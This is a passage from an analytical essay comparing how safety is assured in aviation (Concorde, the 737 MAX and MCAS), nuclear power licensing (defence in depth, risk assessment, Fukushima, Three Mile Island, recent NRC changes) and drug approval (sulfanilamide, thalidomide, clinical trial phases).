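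Dividing by 50,000 flights gives a range from about 0.5 to 111 crashes per million. Airliners in general had roughly one fatal accident per million flights in those years, which is just inside the range. If Concorde had been that safe, it would have had about a 1 in 20 chance of at least one crash. It was probably more dangerous than other airliners, but one crash is too little data to tell by how much.

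Both of Downer's flight counts also look doubtful. He credits the Boeing 737 with 232 million flights over the same period. Judging by Boeing's deliveries, an average of about 2,100 737s existed during those years, so each would have had to make some 4,000 flights a year, or 11 a day. The Aloha aircraft, which flew short hops between islands, averaged about 4,700 a year. Most 737s flew much longer routes, so half his figure is more plausible. His count for Concorde may be too low, since British Airways claimed nearly 50,000 flights for its own fleet and Air France flew Concordes too. A higher count would lower Concorde's crash rate. Neither correction changes the basic contrast, because the 737 had still made at least a thousand times as many flights as Concorde.

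Concorde's near misses support Downer's argument better than its crash does. In June 1979 two tyres failed on an Air France Concorde taking off from Washington, and debris punctured a fuel tank. The crew landed safely 24 minutes later, according to the French accident investigation bureau's *Incident to the Concorde registered F-BVFC operated by Air France*. On 25 July 2000 a tyre burst on another Air France Concorde as it took off from Paris. Fuel poured from a ruptured tank and caught fire, and 113 people died. The Irish Times' *Fuel tanks on Concordes were holed six times* reports that investigators counted 57 tyre bursts since 1976, or about one per thousand flights. The aviation journalist Learmount reported that the investigators judged a burst tyre "not an improbable event on Concorde".

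The BEA also found that some of Concorde's systems malfunctioned more often than those of other aircraft, and said experience with the type was particularly limited because so few were flying. That fits Downer's explanation, but lack of experience was only part of the problem. Operators had known about the tyre problem for 21 years before the crash in Paris. After 1979 the authorities required better wheels and tyres and a system to detect flat tyres, but they left the fuel tanks unprotected until after the crash.

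### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX began as a stable design. In 2011 Boeing decided to fit new engines to the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, and the FAA certified the result as an amendment to the 737's 1967 certificate. Airlines wanted an aircraft their pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. But the new engines were larger and sat further forward, and in some manoeuvres they made the nose rise too easily. Boeing added a software function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

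The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down, pause, and push again for as long as the fault lasted. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser about four times as far.

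The rule against single failures should have prevented this, but it applies only to failures that the manufacturer classes as catastrophic. Boeing had classed unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight two categories lower, as a failure that reduces safety margins. That rating depended on pilots recognising the problem and responding within about four seconds. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

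Boeing's simulator tests were also unrealistic in much the same way as its earlier pressure tests on a new, dry 737 fuselage. Engineers made the stabiliser move by itself but didn't simulate the broken sensor that would cause the movement. In a real failure, the sensor would also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with airspeed and altitude alerts. Pilots would have to work out the cause amid all these warnings, and Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals.

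The FAA might have caught some of this, but it had delegated much of the work. American law allows the agency to authorise a manufacturer's employees to judge, on its behalf, whether a design meets the rules. Without these employees, the FAA would need many more staff to certify a modern airliner. They often know the design better than government engineers, but they work for the company that wants the certificate. Key FAA engineers never learned how powerful MCAS had become.

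On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. A faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS in both aircraft.

### What the FAA did between the crashes

Nobody knew the cause after the Comet crash near Elba, but Boeing and the FAA knew within days of the Lion Air crash that MCAS was involved. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to stop unwanted movement of the stabiliser, but the order didn't mention MCAS. On 3 December the agency completed a risk estimate, which a House committee published a year later. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) puts the estimate at 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years, for an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft, if Boeing changed nothing.

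That is one crash every three years on average. If each aircraft flew 100,000 hours in its life, the whole fleet would fly 480 million hours. Over those hours, a failure occurring at the certification target rate would be expected to cause about half a crash. The FAA predicted roughly 30 times that number.

The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, asked why it hadn't grounded the aircraft, given that similar analyses of other aircraft types had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents. The FAA replied that it had known from the start that the aircraft was unsafe and had used the analysis to help decide what to do, according to the Washington Examiner's *Clear from the beginning*. It added that such estimates often overstate the danger. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own analysis was consistent with the FAA's conclusions.

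The delay was easier to defend because an official who believed the estimate of 15 crashes could still reasonably have thought there was time for a repair. The estimate covered the whole life of a fleet that Boeing had mostly not yet built. Fewer than 400 MAXs were flying, and if each aircraft's risk was spread evenly over 25 years, the estimate implied less than a 2% chance of another crash in the months between the two accidents.

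But FlightGlobal reports that the estimate assumed only 1% of crews would fail to follow the FAA's instructions. There was already reason to doubt this. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault and survived with help from a third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit. The captain's written report left out both the stall warning and the step that had saved them, and the aircraft flew again the next morning. The Ethiopian crew had the FAA's instructions and cut power to the motor that moved the stabiliser, as instructed, but they were flying too fast to move the stabiliser by hand. The motor was running again shortly before the final dive.

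Boeing's classification of MCAS meant that nobody had to make the one-in-a-billion calculation for it, so the MAX crashes were not a failure of that calculation. The mistake was assuming that pilots would cope. The first crash cast serious doubt on that assumption, yet the FAA's temporary remedy relied on it again. Investigators found the cause in time to have prevented the second crash, but the FAA didn't ground the aircraft until 13 March 2019, three days after that crash.

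Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, attributes the MAX crashes to avoidable design shortcomings and links them to Boeing's loss of some of its old engineering culture. He also concedes that regulators can demand more scrutiny of new designs than of light modifications but can never perfectly define a light modification, which is a weakness in design stability itself. The 737 had earned its reputation over decades without MCAS. The MAX's resemblance to earlier 737s made their record relevant, but it also made it easier for MCAS, a dangerous new function, to escape attention.

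### Reforms after the MAX

The FAA spent 20 months reviewing the flight-control system before it let the MAX fly again in November 2020. Boeing's revised software compares the readings from both sensors and doesn't activate if they disagree. It pushes the nose down only once per event, and never so hard that the pilots can't overcome it. Pilots now train for the failure in a simulator.

The next month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA more about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command, and to document how those systems fail and how quickly the manufacturer expects pilots to respond. The FAA itself must examine the assumptions behind a new safety-critical feature before it delegates the work. It also approves the company employees who act on its behalf. These measures address what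 went wrong with MCAS fairly directly. But engineers must still judge how pilots will behave, and in its 2024 guidance the FAA maintains that nobody can reliably quantify the probability of crew error.

On 20 October 2026 the FAA certified the 737 MAX 10, the largest version of the aircraft. *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) describes it as the first commercial aircraft certified under the act's full requirements. But in 2022 Congress had exempted it from one of them, a modern system for alerting the crew to failures. In return, Boeing had to improve the angle-of-attack system and give pilots a way to silence false warnings. New MAXs must have these changes from October 2027, and the rest of the fleet by October 2029 (Ryan, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, 2026).

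Boeing flew the MAX 10 for more than 2,000 hours during certification. By the rule of three, 2,000 hours without a catastrophic failure would show only that such failures happen less often than about once in 670 hours. The rest of the case for the aircraft's safety depends on analysis and the record of earlier 737s. The FAA also still delegates some certification work. According to Jalopnik's *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*, Boeing has recently regained the authority to certify individual aircraft as safe.

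## How nuclear power is licensed with defence in depth

A nuclear regulator licenses the design, construction and operation of one plant at one site, whereas an aviation regulator approves a design that the manufacturer may then sell hundreds of copies of. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) traditionally issued a construction permit and later an operating licence. Since 1989, companies have also been able to apply for a single licence that combines the two. An operating licence lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can extend it by 20 years at a time. The licence sets operating limits, such as how long the plant may run with a backup pump out of service. Reactor operators need their own licences, and the NRC stations inspectors at every plant.

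### What a plant must survive

Reactors are hard to make safe partly because nobody can switch one off completely. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive fuel keeps producing heat, at about 7% of full power at first and about 0.5% after a day. In a large reactor, that 0.5% is about 15 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour. If operators can't replace that water, the fuel melts.

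Before the NRC grants a licence, the applicant has to show that the plant could survive a list of design-basis accidents. The best known is a sudden, complete break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water. The applicant has to show by calculation that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F. The list also includes smaller leaks, the loss of outside electricity, and earthquakes and floods somewhat worse than any in the site's recorded history. For each accident, the applicant must assume that one piece of safety equipment fails as well, so plants have at least two of each essential piece.

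Four physical barriers keep the radioactive material in. The fuel consists of ceramic pellets, which trap most of it. Sealed metal tubes hold the pellets, a thick steel vessel and its pipes enclose the tubes, and a containment building surrounds the vessel. Regulators also expect defence in depth, which means several successive safeguards arranged so that no single failure causes a disaster. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first described five levels of defence in 1988, two years after the Chernobyl accident, according to Yllera (2017), in *Assessment of Defence in Depth*. As NEI Magazine lists them, they are to:

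1. prevent departures from normal operation;
2. detect and control any that occur;
3. use safety systems and procedures to prevent damage to the core;
4. limit the consequences of an accident that damages the core anyway;
5. limit the harm from any radioactive release, for example by evacuating people.

The IAEA says that if operators apply defence in depth properly, even combined failures at more than one level won't endanger the next level or harm the public. That depends on the levels being separate in practice, and an added safeguard can itself cause an accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

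### Estimating the chance of a meltdown

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely a meltdown is, because showing that a plant would survive every accident on the list doesn't establish that likelihood. They identify the events that could start an accident and draw an event tree for each one, with a branch wherever a safeguard might work or fail. They calculate how often each path would occur by multiplying the frequency of the starting event by the probabilities along the path. They then add up the frequencies of the paths that end in a badly overheated core to get the plant's core-damage frequency.

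A real assessment has thousands of paths, but a small tree with invented numbers shows the method. Suppose a plant loses grid power once every 20 years. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails 1 time in 100, so both fail 1 time in 10,000 if their failures are unrelated. If both fail, a pump driven by the reactor's steam can cool the core until the pump's batteries run down. The pump fails 1 time in 10. If it works, there is a 1 in 10 chance that nobody restores power in time.

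| After the grid fails | Calculation | Frequency per year | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one generator runs | 0.05 × 0.9999 | 0.05 | Safe |
| No generator; pump works; power returns in time | 0.05 × 0.0001 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.00000405 | Safe |
| No generator; pump works; power returns too late | 0.05 × 0.0001 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.00000045 | Damaged |
| No generator; pump fails | 0.05 × 0.0001 × 0.1 | 0.0000005 | Damaged |

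The two paths to a damaged core add up to 0.00000095 a year, or about once in a million reactor-years. (A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.)

### When safeguards fail together

The weak point in this calculation is the 1 in 10,000. Two generators of the same model probably have the same design faults, use the same fuel and rely on the same mechanics. Suppose that a tenth of each generator's failures have a cause that disables both. The shared cause then strikes 1 time in 1,000. Each generator also fails by itself 9 times in 1,000, and those failures coincide only by chance. The probability of losing both is

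0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.001081

or about 1 in 900. That is 11 times worse than 1 in 10,000, and it raises the frequency of core damage in the event tree from once in a million years to about once in 100,000. A third identical generator would hardly help. If all failures were independent, it would cut the chance of losing every generator to 1 in a million, but the shared cause would still disable all three 1 time in 1,000. A generator of a different kind, in a different place, would do far more good.

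In a common-cause failure, one event disables several safeguards at once. Such a failure destroyed three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The three reactors that were running shut down, and the emergency generators started as designed. About 50 minutes later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site. The operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had prepared for less than 6 metres. Most of the generators were in basements, and the water stopped them. A few were higher up and stayed dry, but the water flooded the switchgear that connected them to the plant. Only one generator still supplied power, and the staff saved reactors 5 and 6 by sharing its power between them. At reactors 2 and 3, steam-driven pumps cooled the cores for more than a day, but the pumps stopped before power returned.

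Downer points out that the plant's safety assessment was wrong about the size of a possible tsunami and about the independence of the generators. The first mistake was avoidable, because the company's own engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. Managers responded by commissioning more research.

Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud of EDF, which runs France's reactors, argue in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (2017) that Fukushima confirmed the merits of defence in depth. Evacuation, the fifth level, kept radiation doses low, although the upheaval contributed to more than 2,000 deaths, mostly of old people. But the tsunami had disabled several levels in one afternoon because they all needed electricity. In 2012 the NRC ordered American operators to keep portable pumps and generators where a flood or earthquake that disabled the installed ones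 would be unlikely to damage them too.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island began early on 28 March 1979, when the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to let steam out, and the reactor shut down. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed.

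Emergency pumps began replacing the water automatically. The operators turned the pumps down because a gauge showed a high water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor. Their instructors had taught them never to let this tank fill up. The level was high because steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water into the tank. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and people nearby received very little radiation.

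Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents in response to Three Mile Island. He argued that such accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts affect each other in ways nobody can foresee and too quickly for anyone to step in. A normal accident is unlikely to repeat an earlier one, but the combination of events at Three Mile Island had occurred before. On 24 September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the same kind of valve stuck open on a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators saw the same misleading water level and cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and after about 20 minutes the operators realised what was happening and closed another valve to stop the leak.

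An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox understood how serious this was. In February 1978 he urged the company to tell operators not to cut back the water too early, but the company never sent the warning to the plants. The same thing had happened in aviation four years earlier, when United's warning about an approach to Washington never reached TWA.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. It reported in October 1979 that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have remained minor if people had handled it properly. It found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had concentrated on huge pipe breaks and neglected the small leaks that were more likely, and that nobody had a reliable way of turning one plant's experience into instructions for the others. Operators afterwards trained on simulators that copied their own control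 rooms. They also got new emergency procedures based on symptoms such as falling pressure, so they could respond without first working out which accident they were in.

### Peer review and the search for precursors

Plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979. A serious accident at any plant could turn the public against them all, so each had a reason to care how well the others ran theirs. About every two years, an institute team that includes staff from other companies spends a couple of weeks watching people work at a plant, then grades the plant. The institute can't fine or close a plant, but chief executives see how their plants compare, and insurers take the grades into account. After the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty, the institute sent the owner's board a damning assessment, and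 the company's chairman and president soon left. The public doesn't see the grades, so it's easier for people to be frank, but this also makes outside scrutiny harder.

David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on the institute's advisory board, credits the institute in the Los Angeles Times with making reactors safer and more profitable, and he recommends something similar for AI. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have produced around 90% since the early 2000s, largely because they break down less. But the NRC was also tightening its rules over the same years, and better-run companies were buying up plants, so the institute wasn't the only cause of the improvement.

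The NRC's own answer to the missed warning was its accident sequence precursor programme, which calculates how close each incident came to a meltdown. Analysts enter what actually happened into the plant's event tree and work out the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. Suppose that the plant in the example loses grid power and one generator doesn't start. If failures are independent, the other generator fails 1 time in 100, and the steam pump or the restoration of power then fails 19 times in 100:

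0.01 × 0.19 = 0.0019

or about 1 in 500. With the shared cause included, one generator's failure is evidence that the other may have the same problem. The chance that it fails too rises to about 11 in 100, and the incident came within 1 in 50 of a meltdown.

The NRC counts an incident as a precursor if the estimated chance that it would lead to core damage is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if the chance is at least 1 in 1,000. A significant precursor occurred in 2002, again at Davis-Besse, and no others followed in the next two decades. Acid in leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspectors and the institute's reviewers had both missed the leak for years.

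### Predicted and observed meltdowns

WASH-1400, the first full probabilistic assessment of American reactors, came out in 1975. A team under the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen studied two plants and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Reviewers concluded in 1978 that the method was sound but that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The study correctly rated small leaks and human error as bigger dangers than a giant pipe break, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC later adopted a goal of no more than one case of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years.

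The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. That should have produced one meltdown at WASH-1400's rate, or two at the rate in the NRC's goal. There have been three major accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), in which five cores melted. The size of the gap depends on which rate one uses and whether one counts accidents or melted cores.

| What to count | Observed rate | 95% interval |
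|---|---|---|
| 3 accidents | 1 in 6,700 reactor-years | 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300 |
| 5 melted cores | 1 in 4,000 reactor-years | 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 1,700 |

If WASH-1400 was right, the chance of at least three accidents was about 8%, which is some evidence against its prediction but not enough to reject it. The chance of at least five melted cores was 0.4%, but that figure treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent, which is the same error as treating the plant's generators as independent. Counting accidents is therefore a better way to test the prediction, though counting cores is still the right way to estimate how many will melt.

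Other choices about what to count also change the estimated meltdown rate. Downer cites one estimate of a serious meltdown every 3,000 reactor-years, roughly the rate given by five melted cores at the time of Fukushima, and another of between 1 in 1,300 and 1 in 3,600. Including partial melts and experimental reactors such as Fermi raises the rate. Defenders of Western reactors would leave out Chernobyl, a Soviet design without a full containment building. Downer reasonably replies that excluding accidents at different kinds of reactor means also excluding the years those reactors ran without an accident, which shrinks the safety record.

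WASH-1400 covered American reactors, so their record is the closest comparison for its estimate. They have had one meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, which gives a 95% interval of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 per reactor-year. The WASH-1400 estimate is well within that interval, but an estimate ten times higher would be too.

### Too few reactors, and too varied

Downer thinks results this vague are unavoidable. He writes that even if all of the roughly 400 reactors operating before Fukushima had run without an accident since the nuclear age began, their record would still be about ten times too short to show the reliability that regulators require. That seems too strong for the NRC's goal of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below that takes about 30,000 accident-free reactor-years, and 400 reactors running for 57 years would provide 22,800. His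 claim is true, and even understated, for the far lower rates that manufacturers calculate for new designs.

Reactors also differ from one another much more than jetliners do. Some use ordinary water as a coolant and others use heavy water or gas, each type has gone through several generations, and builders adapt each plant to the earthquakes and floods expected at its site. Downer thinks aviation regulators really infer a new design's reliability from the record of nearly identical predecessors. The NRC therefore can't do the same for reactors, and has to rely on the tests and calculations themselves. Lessons from one reactor also carry over less well to others. Any operator can learn from Fukushima not to put all the generators in a basement, but a finding as specific as the one about the Aloha 737's rivets may apply to only a few reactors.

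He wants governments to plan for meltdowns instead of treating them as too improbable to matter. A 1957 American study examined what a major accident would do, but he argues that officials mostly stopped asking that question after WASH-1400. Evacuation plans assumed small leaks, and companies kept building several reactors side by side, where an accident at one can endanger the others.

Supporters of risk assessment can point to precursors, which are far more common than meltdowns and test the parts of the calculation. If generators fail to start more often than the event tree assumes, analysts find out within a few years and correct the number. The decline in serious precursors is good evidence that American plants have become safer, but weaker evidence about the actual rate of meltdowns, because the NRC uses the same event trees to decide how serious each incident was. If analysts leave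 a cause out of the tree, such as a flood reaching every generator, it is missing from both the estimated meltdown rate and the severity ratings.

France has come closest to aviation's design stability, with 57 working reactors of one basic type, all run by EDF. A lesson from one reactor often applies to dozens of others, but they often share its faults too. After inspectors found unexpected cracks in the emergency cooling pipes of one reactor in 2021, EDF had to keep about a dozen reactors shut for checks and repairs, and in 2022 French nuclear output fell to its lowest in more than 30 years.

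Newer designs also avoid some of the old weaknesses. Westinghouse's AP1000 can cool itself for three days without electricity, using gravity and the natural circulation of water, so losing every generator would not by itself melt the core. The company calculates about one case of core damage in 2 million reactor-years. The design gives strong reason to expect an improvement, but operating experience has barely tested that figure. The six AP1000s that started up between 2018 and 2024 have run for about 40 reactor-years without core damage, which by the rule of three shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1 in 13 reactor-years.

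### Did licensing make nuclear power expensive?

Critics of the NRC think its caution has done more harm than good. American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* criticises the old process for bringing only two reactors into operation in nearly 40 years. That count is correct for the combined licence of 1989, under which only Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia have started up, but several reactors with older permits also opened in that time. Like Wildavsky, the critics also argue that slow, expensive approval prevents people from gaining experience with new designs. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent about $500 million getting the NRC to approve its first design.

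The history supports them only in part. After Three Mile Island, the NRC changed its requirements while dozens of plants were under construction, and builders had to tear out finished work. But orders had already stopped before the accident because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. Researchers at MIT found that indirect costs such as engineering and supervision made up 72% of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Changing rules probably caused some of that increase and poor management some of the rest. South Korea reported falling costs when the same companies built similar reactors repeatedly, which suggests that a country can license reactors strictly and still learn to build them more cheaply. Costs rose in France, though, despite standard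 designs.

The two Vogtle reactors ran into serious problems after they were licensed. The NRC took nearly four years to approve them. Construction then ran about seven years late, and the cost rose from around $14 billion to around $35 billion. The builders had started before finishing the detailed design, and Westinghouse went bankrupt during construction. The licensing rules made this worse by requiring NRC approval for many changes during construction, but a faster initial approval would have saved only a small part of the delay. NuScale also got NRC approval, but its first customers then cancelled their project because the electricity would have cost too much.

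### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The order also set deadlines for decisions, which are 18 months for a new reactor and 12 for keeping an existing one running, according to Power Magazine. The NRC is already working faster. In September 2026 it approved construction of a small modular reactor after 14 months, compared with the 36 it would once have expected, according to *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026) on Freedom Bunker, a blog that favours the changes.

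The same post reports that the agency's staff fell from 2,957 to 2,477 in two years. Most of the people Congress's auditors interviewed weren't worried about safety, but thought it was too soon to judge whether new methods had made up for the lost staff. Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, was more concerned and told Congress that the agency had lost its most experienced people.

Outside checks are shrinking too. A rule that the NRC finalised in October 2026 requires public hearings on disputed applications, which often took years, to finish within 6 to 18 months (The Vanguard USA, *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings*, 2026). In November the agency moved to confine its independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to what the law requires, with a focus on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. Unless significant objections arrive, the committee will no longer automatically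 review applications to extend old plants' licences (The Vanguard USA, *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*, 2026). Concentrating on new designs makes sense because they have the least service experience, but old reactors can develop serious faults too, as when a hole formed at Davis-Besse, a conventional reactor that had been running for more than 20 years.

The NRC also proposes to drop a 50-year-old requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already under the legal limit. Supporters of the change say that nobody knows when a dose is low enough to satisfy this rule, so companies keep paying for more protection. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists responds, in WYSO's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), that companies would lose their incentive to keep up practices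 that protect people. In a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September, senators asked whether the NRC had considered how its 27 rule changes would together affect safety. The question is fair because the NRC relies on defence in depth, and each change might be harmless only as long as the other layers stay as they were.

The government has made it much easier to build test reactors. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) counts seven small reactors that achieved a chain reaction in 2026, five of them in programmes that let companies work under the Energy Department's authority without an NRC licence. This is close to what Morone and Woodhouse recommended, because a very small reactor limits the damage from a mistake and gives engineers results quickly. But these were brief physics tests, and one company has already taken its reactor apart to make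 room for the next version. Such tests can show that a design works, but they provide almost no evidence about accidents that happen once in 10,000 years.

In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies reuse data from such government-approved tests when they apply for a commercial licence. The agency says it will still review each design independently, though some commenters doubted this, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Companies with unusual designs can also choose a new licensing route called Part 53, which the NRC approved in March. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, explains that probabilistic risk assessment mostly supplements other evidence under the older rules but is central under Part 53, where it helps determine which equipment counts as safety equipment and how a plant plans for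 emergencies. Part 53 spares builders from rules written for water-cooled reactors unlike theirs, but it also means that the designs with the shortest records will depend most heavily on calculated risks.

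## How drugs are tested before approval and watched afterwards

A drug company can give a new drug to thousands of people in trials before selling it, and record what happens to them. Nuclear engineers have to calculate the chance of a meltdown because they can't run thousands of copies of a new reactor. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the trial results to decide whether the company may sell the drug. Congress gave the agency most of this power after two disasters.

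### Sulfanilamide and thalidomide

Sulfanilamide cured streptococcal infections, and people had taken it safely as tablets and powder. In 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid version. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. The company sold the mixture after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage* (1995) puts the deaths at 105, and many of the victims were children with sore throats.

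According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), a few animal tests would have revealed the danger, and medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol damaged the kidneys. But no law required the company to test the product. The FDA sent out nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists and recovered more than 97% of the liquid. It could legally do this only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the company would have broken no law. In 1938 Congress required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

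Under the 1938 act, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, kept refusing the application because the company had sent too little clinical evidence, especially about long-term use. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to babies born with hands and feet growing directly from their shoulders and hips. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide. Merrell had meanwhile given the unapproved drug to nearly 20,000 American patients, and the FDA found 17 affected births.

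Kelsey had insisted on better evidence, though she hadn't predicted the birth defects. The resulting delay gave doctors time to discover them in countries that had approved the drug. The United States avoided most of the damage by certifying slowly, but it also learned from failures abroad.

In 1962, Congress required companies to prove that a drug worked and to get FDA approval before selling it. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* adds that companies also had to report serious side effects after approval. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices and misleading advertising since 1959, and public outrage over thalidomide helped his bill pass. The requirement to prove effectiveness had little to do with thalidomide itself, which did work as a sedative. The FDA then reviewed the drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone, and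 judged about a third of them ineffective, according to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

### From the first volunteer to the label

Before a company tests a drug on people, it sends the FDA the results of animal tests, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trials. The agency has 30 days to stop the trial if it would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk. An ethics committee also has to approve the trial. The drug then normally goes through three phases of trials, for which the FDA's *Step 3* gives typical numbers.

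| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Look for early signs of benefit and common side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Measure the benefit and gather most of the safety evidence | 25–30% |

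Multiplying the percentages in the last column shows that only about 6 or 7 in 100 drugs get through all three phases.

Testing a drug on a few people first limits how many a mistake can hurt, if researchers wait for the results before they continue. In London in 2006, staff gave six volunteers an experimental antibody called TGN1412 within minutes of one another, and all six suffered organ failure but survived. European regulators later advised researchers to watch the first volunteer for a while before giving a new drug to the next.

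In most phase 3 trials, a computer assigns each patient at random to the new drug or to a comparison, which may be an existing treatment or a placebo (a dummy pill). If doctors chose, they might give the new drug to patients who were likely to recover anyway. Random assignment makes the two groups roughly alike, even in ways that nobody has thought of. Where possible, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking what, so their hopes can't influence the results.

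An independent committee reviews the results during the trial. It can recommend stopping if the drug is clearly doing harm, if it works so well that withholding it would be wrong, or if the trial no longer has a realistic chance of showing a benefit. But checking repeatedly makes a false result more likely. By the usual statistical standard, a drug with no effect has a 5% chance of producing a difference that looks real. If the committee applies that standard five times during the trial, the chance rises to about 14%. Researchers therefore write the stopping rules in advance and require much stronger evidence to stop early.

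The company sends its results to the FDA, whose reviewers examine data on individual patients and often redo the analysis. A standard review of a new drug takes about a year. Every drug has side effects, so the reviewers ask whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular use. If they approve the drug, they also settle the wording of its label, which lists the approved uses, doses and known dangers. The most serious dangers go in a boxed warning at the top. Doctors may still prescribe the drug for other purposes, so people often take it in ways the trials didn't cover.

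### Why nobody has to know how a drug works

The FDA can approve a drug before anyone fully understands how it works, because a trial measures directly whether patients do better. Doctors had prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before the British pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Researchers still don't fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder.

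A convincing explanation of why a drug should work can be wrong. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those heartbeats. Many concluded that the drugs would save lives. But in a large randomised trial, 56 of the 730 patients on the drugs died, compared with 22 of the 725 on a placebo.

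A useful trial has to include patients like those who will later take the drug. Companies often leave out pregnant women and people with several illnesses, so a trial may reveal little about how the drug affects them. Researchers also have to decide in advance which outcome counts as success. If they test 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% significance threshold and report whichever looks best, a useless drug has a 64% chance of appearing to affect at least one.

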